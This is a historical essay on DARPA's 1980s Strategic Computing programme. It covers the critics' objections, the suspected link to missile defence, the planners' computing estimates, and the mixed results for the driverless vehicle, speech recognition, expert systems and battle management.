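By the following March Cooper was back to defend an increase to $95 million. *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984), a post to an online AI discussion group, copied a trade newspaper's report of his testimony. Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the balance of military power might depend on "superintelligent computers", and that the new machines were "specifically aimed at critical military applications". Newman objected that DARPA's defenders had always said its computer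 research served civilian industry equally well. The group's moderator replied that earlier work on image understanding also had military aims and was still useful to industry. He thought only "the military's boldness in expressing its own importance" had changed. He had a point about the research, but Cooper had insisted on that boldness.

### The objection to autonomous weapons

The most organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at the Xerox centre where Conway worked, and its members' main concern was nuclear war. They objected first to what they called "killer robots". They argued that if applications really drove the programme, someone who designed a chip or studied language for DARPA was helping to build a weapon. They expected the driverless vehicle, which DARPA presented as a scout,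 to become a robot tank, and asked who would teach it to recognise friendly troops, or women and children in its path.

The plan supports much of the critics' case, although DARPA could say that the vehicle's planned mission was reconnaissance and that better machines would leave people free to set objectives and make the important judgments. The plan describes future "completely autonomous" vehicles that could carry out attack missions, and it lists weapons delivery among the possible uses of a driverless land vehicle. It also records that commanders were worried about how such systems would behave in the move from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

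The critics' other objection was that AI did not work well enough. Severo Ornstein, a leading critic, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype", and he and the AI researcher Terry Winograd argued that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. Both sides recognized that computers could be unreliable in war. The plan describes a radar, used in a recent war, that was supposed to track aircraft automatically. The enemy sent planes in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept jittering around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them, and engineers at home took several days to write and deliver a correction.

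DARPA concluded from such failures that the armed forces needed more adaptable computers, while the critics concluded that computers should not make such decisions at all. The plan proposed expert systems, whose rules people could inspect and change quickly. That might well have shortened the repair from days to hours, but it would not have helped the first time the four aircraft appeared, unless somebody had already thought of the trick and written a rule for it. On this point the critics had the better argument, at least where a first mistake could start a nuclear war.

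### The link with missile defence

Many of them also suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's project to defend against nuclear missiles. Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, and DARPA first told Congress about Strategic Computing three weeks later. Cooper says he named both programmes. The plan calls missile defence an "extremely stressing example" of a task in which people would have to rely almost entirely on automatic systems. Cooper also mentioned the two programmes together in testimony more than once. In 1984 DARPA transferred its gallium arsenide work to SDI.

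A Senate hearing on missile defence made the suspicion worse. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to decide anything before the system fired. Cooper called the question hypothetical, grew irritated and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden answered that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you".

The evidence against a hidden link is stronger. Kahn had written his first draft six months before Reagan's speech, and none of the three applications was for missile defence. Cooper later said that he had not expected SDI's technologies to succeed in his lifetime and had moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA. This is his own account, but he did give up the gallium arsenide programme and about $400 million, which would have been unlikely if the two programmes were secretly linked. Roland and Shiman found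 no sign that Strategic Computing hid money for SDI. They also found little work on missile defence in it before the mid-1980s, when one DARPA manager offered SDI his advice in return for some lost funding. Even Jacky, who opposed both programmes, calls Strategic Computing "another military project active at the same time as SDI" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. The two programmes shared some technology and, for a while, an agency. The critics were wrong about the budget, but it was reasonable to expect a machine built to manage a naval battle to interest people planning a missile defence.

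### Designing around technology that did not exist

Roland and Shiman identify a more basic difficulty. An engineer starting work on the driverless vehicle has to choose a computer for it. If the engineer buys an existing one, the vehicle creates no need for new computer research. If the engineer waits for the new parallel machines, nobody can say when the vehicle will be ready. The engineer could design for a machine that researchers have promised by a certain date, but then either the research is not very ambitious or the date is a guess. Kahn had acknowledged in a July 1983 version of his draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule.

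The plan partly answers this by saying that its time lines are not a closed schedule, in which every task waits for a particular earlier one, and that managers could take up new discoveries. It also says that DARPA would base its application goals on credible forecasts of the technology, and use the same applications to push the technology harder. This is circular, but it could have worked if the forecasts had been good and someone had kept adjusting the applications and the technology to each other.

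The plan provided for that adjustment through advisory panels, quarterly reviews, electronic mail and a time line that participants could consult on their screens. Kahn had a fuller scheme in mind but seldom wrote it down. "The plan was for public consumption, not for private management," Cooper said later. Coordination was Conway's strength, but she and Kahn spent the first half of 1984 competing for control of the programme. Cooper moved it into his own office in July. By November DARPA had a new office for applications, but it managed only one of the five application programmes. Three other offices managed the rest, including IPTO, which had one of them and kept most of the technology base that the applications were supposed to pull forward. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA in 1985.

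DARPA's planners recommended simulating naval battles on the Butterfly, a parallel computer under development at Kahn's old firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman. Its evaluation was not due until mid-1986, so the managers responsible for battle management had to decide whether to count on it or look for a computer they could already buy.

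## What the 1983 plan predicted and what was achieved

The 1983 plan described a naval battle management system for the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would show where enemy and friendly forces were, rank guesses about what the enemy intended, suggest responses and simulate how each would turn out. Once the commander had chosen one, the system would write the orders, send them out and monitor for signs that they were not working. DARPA's planners thought this would take about 20,000 rules and 10 BIPS (billions of instructions per second), with another 1 BIPS to understand English.

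The pilot's associate had to understand a fighter pilot speaking through a face mask in noise of up to 115 decibels. It would take over routine chores and learn its pilot's habits, so that if a wing was damaged it could reset the controls to the sensitivity the pilot preferred. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone might take several thousand rules.

Under the plan, the Army's driverless vehicle would cross up to 50 km of open country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer around obstacles, check its position against landmarks, and report on any targets it found at its destination. Its computers had to fit within 15 cubic feet, roughly the inside of a household refrigerator, and use less than a kilowatt.

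### Estimating the computers

The planners explained their reasoning most fully for the vehicle. They started from a university robot that drove itself along corridors and needed 900 seconds (15 minutes) of computing for each metre. A person walks about 1.4 metres a second, so a robot at walking pace has 0.7 seconds for each metre and needs a computer about 1,300 times as fast. The planners rounded this to three orders of magnitude. At 60 km/h the robot has 0.06 seconds for each metre, and the computer must be 15,000 times as fast.

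The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second (BIPS), when the most powerful conventional computers ran at 30 to 40 million (MIPS). If the corridor robot's computer ran at about 1 MIPS, an ordinary speed for a laboratory machine then, 15,000 times that is 15 BIPS, which is within the estimated range. For their long-range goals in vision, the planners wanted a trillion operations per second, which they called a millionfold improvement. But they also wrote that affordable machines ran at just under 100 million operations per second at best, and a trillion is only about 10,000 times that. The larger factor makes sense if they were again comparing with a machine that ran at about one million.

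Route planning looked easier than vision and would need only a small fraction of the computing power. It would take 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, whereas existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Applying one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 20,000 instructions per rule, the vehicle would need 140 MIPS for its reasoning.

These calculations are all about speed, and they are based on the assumptions that the robot's program would interpret outdoor scenes correctly if it ran fast enough and that expert systems mainly needed more rules and faster computers.

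### Advice from the Defense Science Board

DARPA had heard doubts about the first assumption before it published the plan. A task force on military uses of the new computers met at Stanford in August 1983, with Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, as its secretary. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983) record a briefing by Tom Binford, a Stanford vision researcher. Binford thought parallel computers would suit the lowest level of vision, where a program performs the same simple operation on every part of an image. It was not clear how to use them at the higher levels, where the program has to identify what the image shows.

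Edward Feigenbaum told the same meeting that AI researchers were working at the limits of their machines, and that an expert system for designing chips needed 1,000 to 10,000 times the power of a Xerox 1100, a computer then used in AI research. Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, one of Feigenbaum's companies, expected that unless somebody hurried them, the armed forces would take about ten years to adopt expert systems, which was the whole length of DARPA's programme.

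The task force finished its work in December 1984. Its chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had worked with Feigenbaum on DENDRAL. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) calls DARPA "absolutely right" to use the three applications to force the technology forward and to measure it. The members could not agree on when such systems would be ready, and printed their conflicting views in signed appendices. There was concern that optimistic dates might distort what the armed forces bought over the next decade. The members also disagreed about whether driverless vehicles would be useful in combat, and advised DARPA to develop applications in which one of the services was actively involved.

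Lederberg's group also compared a typical laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to answer, with a "life or death" system that would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. A faster computer could help with the speed, but people had to write the rules, and the group warned that this might cost more than everything else combined. The 475 rules in MYCIN, the medical program of the 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that rate, the carrier group's 20,000 rules would take more than 800 person-years.

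DARPA's planners knew that collecting rules was the slowest part of building expert systems, and they put much of their effort in this area into speeding it up. They could answer doubts about timing by saying that their time lines were adjustable.

### The targets and the results

The table compares some of DARPA's targets with the state of the art in 1983 and with the results Roland and Shiman reported. Due dates are American fiscal years, which begin in the previous October.

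| Field | In 1983 | Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A robot avoided obstacles in corridors, at 15 minutes a metre | Match landmarks with a map in simple terrain | 1988 | In 1987 a vehicle crossed open country using a map and its sensors |
| Vision | | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 1992 | DARPA had dropped the goal by 1987 |
| Speech | DARPA's 1970s programs had come nowhere near real time | Sentences from 1,000 words, after adapting to the speaker | 1988 | 1,000 words at 95 per cent accuracy by 1987 |
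| Speech | | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, moderate noise | 1992 | Working by the end of the programme |
| Language | A few commercial products accepted typed English | Understand commands and questions to a database | 1986 | In use on Navy data in 1986, with about 5,000 words |
| Language | | Understand paragraphs of intelligence about air threats | 1988 | In 1986 a program processed Navy reports of broken air compressors |
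| Expert systems | About 2,000 rules, at 50 to 100 a second | 30,000 rules, at 12,000 a second | End of programme | Not reached; by 1987 the aim was 10,000 rules or more |

Speech recognition had the best results. Carnegie Mellon's program recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker in January 1986, and 1,000 words a year or so later. It ran at "10 times real time", which in this field normally means ten seconds of computing for each second of speech. Roland and Shiman conclude that the final results beat the plan's numbers. However, the listed speech targets include no error rate, which made them easier to meet. If 95 per cent accuracy means getting each word right 95 times in 100, and the errors are independent, a program with that accuracy would get a ten-word order entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time.

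Speech researchers had found a method that improved with faster computers. They divided English into 48 sounds, plus silence, and used statistical models to estimate from recordings how likely a given signal was to represent each sound. Because "right" and "write" sound the same, the program also counted which words tend to follow one another. It chose "turn right" over "turn write" because the first was far more common, so nobody had to write a rule for that case. More recordings gave better estimates, and a faster computer could process more of them.

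Expert systems had no such method. DARPA hoped to avoid building each one from scratch, so it paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop a general-purpose "shell", a program with built-in reasoning machinery to which users would add only their own rules. Teknowledge's shell was late and did less than the company had promised, although contractors used it to build the pilot's associate. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved their own part of the problem, but the parts did not fit together. Builders of the military applications went back to writing separate software for each job.

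Hayes-Roth, who ran the Teknowledge project, wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the day had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". In 1987, Jack Schwartz had similarly attributed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks. Hayes-Roth's judgment counts heavily against the idea that more rules would produce intelligence, because he had every reason to want that idea to be true.

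### The vehicle on the road

Clinton Kelly, who managed the vehicle programme at DARPA, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was reasonable. "I took those numbers," he said later, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers protested, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that Kelly thought was too easy and the researchers thought was too hard. The vehicle's dates were partly forecasts and partly a way to put pressure on the researchers.

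In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high. Its first public test came in May 1985, six months earlier than planned, on a paved road near Denver. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.4 km/h, and steered by its own vision for 870 of them. For the rest it relied on dead reckoning, which the rules allowed for up to a quarter of the distance.

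The vehicle drove more than 800 times as fast as the corridor robot, less than two years after the plan appeared. Very little of the gain can have come from new computers, because the vehicle used a commercial image processor and some circuit boards that were essentially personal computers. Martin had given it the much easier task of finding the two edges of a road and staying between them.

Even following the road proved difficult. The program mistook mud on the tarmac for the shoulder of the road. Shadows, asphalt patches and, in autumn, low sun glittering on polished pebbles in the surface also caused errors. The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-finding software, went through four versions. The first sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, and the third could handle hills but not curves. The fourth handled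 both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. A faster machine would have helped with that, but not with the errors of Carnegie Mellon's own test vehicle, which mistook tree trunks for roads because they had such clear edges.

By 1987 the vehicle was much better. That summer a team from Hughes Aircraft got it to plan and drive a route across open country, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, which Roland and Shiman say no autonomous vehicle had done before. In November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. It was still far short of the goal of 60 km/h across country.

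The vehicle was also DARPA's main test of application pull, and it did badly in that role. Martin was at work by August 1984, but the first vision researchers did not get their contracts until January 1985, and others waited until 1986. Martin's engineers had to give a public demonstration every few months, so they could not risk untried software and bought what was already available. Researchers who had expected to test their ideas on the vehicle found it in use for demonstration rehearsals. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, who reviewed the project the day after the November test, called it "too much demo-driven". Kanade's university had a rival vehicle, but other researchers made the same complaint, and DARPA accepted it and quietly dropped the milestones.

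This is hard to reconcile with the planners' claim that their time lines would adapt. DARPA held Martin to its dates for three years and added extra ones, then abandoned them all. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was slow, huge and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

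Carnegie Mellon continued work on Navlab, a converted van that at first moved at ten centimetres a second. Its successor, built from an Army truck in 1991, reached 62 miles an hour (about 100 km/h) on the highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples, an approach Strategic Computing had largely neglected.

### The other applications

The Navy's programme went better, partly because the Navy wanted it. Its developers installed a test system next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data as the staff, and changed it when officers complained. The first part, an expert system called FRESH, kept track of which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do work that took the staff 15 hours. Roland and Shiman consider this the most successful of the original applications.

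FRESH was useful, but it did much less than the plan had described. It did not guess at enemy intentions, and an hour and a half is too long for a commander under attack to wait. Four more expert systems were to compare opposing forces, simulate campaigns, write plans and develop strategy. Work on the first began in August 1987, almost a year late, and on the others not until 1988. A separate system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* impressed the Navy during exercises in 1986 but could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they worked with invented data and never saw the knowledge that the Navy put into it.

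DARPA added an Army version in the mid-1980s, intended to cut the time needed to plan a corps's battle from three days to two hours. The Army paid part of the cost and tried out prototypes as they appeared. One prototype for analysing intelligence got enthusiastic reviews from the division that used it.

In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, to work on the pilot's associate. The companies paid half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. By 1987 pilots were testing a 200-word speech recogniser from Texas Instruments in F-16s, two years before the plan called for a cockpit system of that size. The associate itself was still being prepared for its first decisive demonstration, in March 1988.

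These results seem to support the Defense Science Board's advice to favour applications with an active user. The Navy, Army and Air Force projects all had one, but the driverless vehicle did not.

### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Some people in the programme blamed its failures on a lack of money. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million in 1986, but after cuts in Congress and a grant earmarked for Syracuse University, it had $104 million. The cuts fell mainly on computer design, whose budget dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within the year, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. The cuts help to explain why the vehicle and the battle management systems did not get all the parallel computers they had been promised, but they explain much less about the expert system shells, since DARPA renewed both shell contracts in 1986.

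Computer design did well despite the cuts. Roland and Shiman give the programme's goal as a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. In 1988 the second model of the Connection Machine, a computer with some 65,000 small processors, sustained between two and ten billion on large problems. That was still far below the trillion that the planners wanted for vision, so nobody fully tested their assumption about speed. But of the programme's AI fields, vision gained the least from the extra computing power it did receive.

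Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computer office in September 1987. He thought the agency should wait for a promising wave and ride it, like a surfer, but that in AI it had been swimming against the current. He also thought the field lacked basic ideas and that money would not produce them, saying "you are not going to row to the moon". Combined spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz was not always a fair judge. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him their progress in speech, driving and language, he told them he saw no new ideas, though he later increased funding for speech and for Navlab.

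He chose parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the programme, had already drafted a plan in 1987 to shift the work from machines for AI towards machines for scientific calculation. His new goal was a teraflops computer, which could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second. By 1992 outsiders took this to be DARPA's goal. Bell (1992) complained in *Ultracomputers* of the agency's "military-like, tactical focus on teraflops and massive parallelism", and thought that such machines would need new algorithms and programs.

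Danny Hillis invented the Connection Machine to do AI. His company, Thinking Machines, sold 125 of them, only about a tenth to commercial customers. Many seem to have sat unused in laboratories because they lacked software. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.
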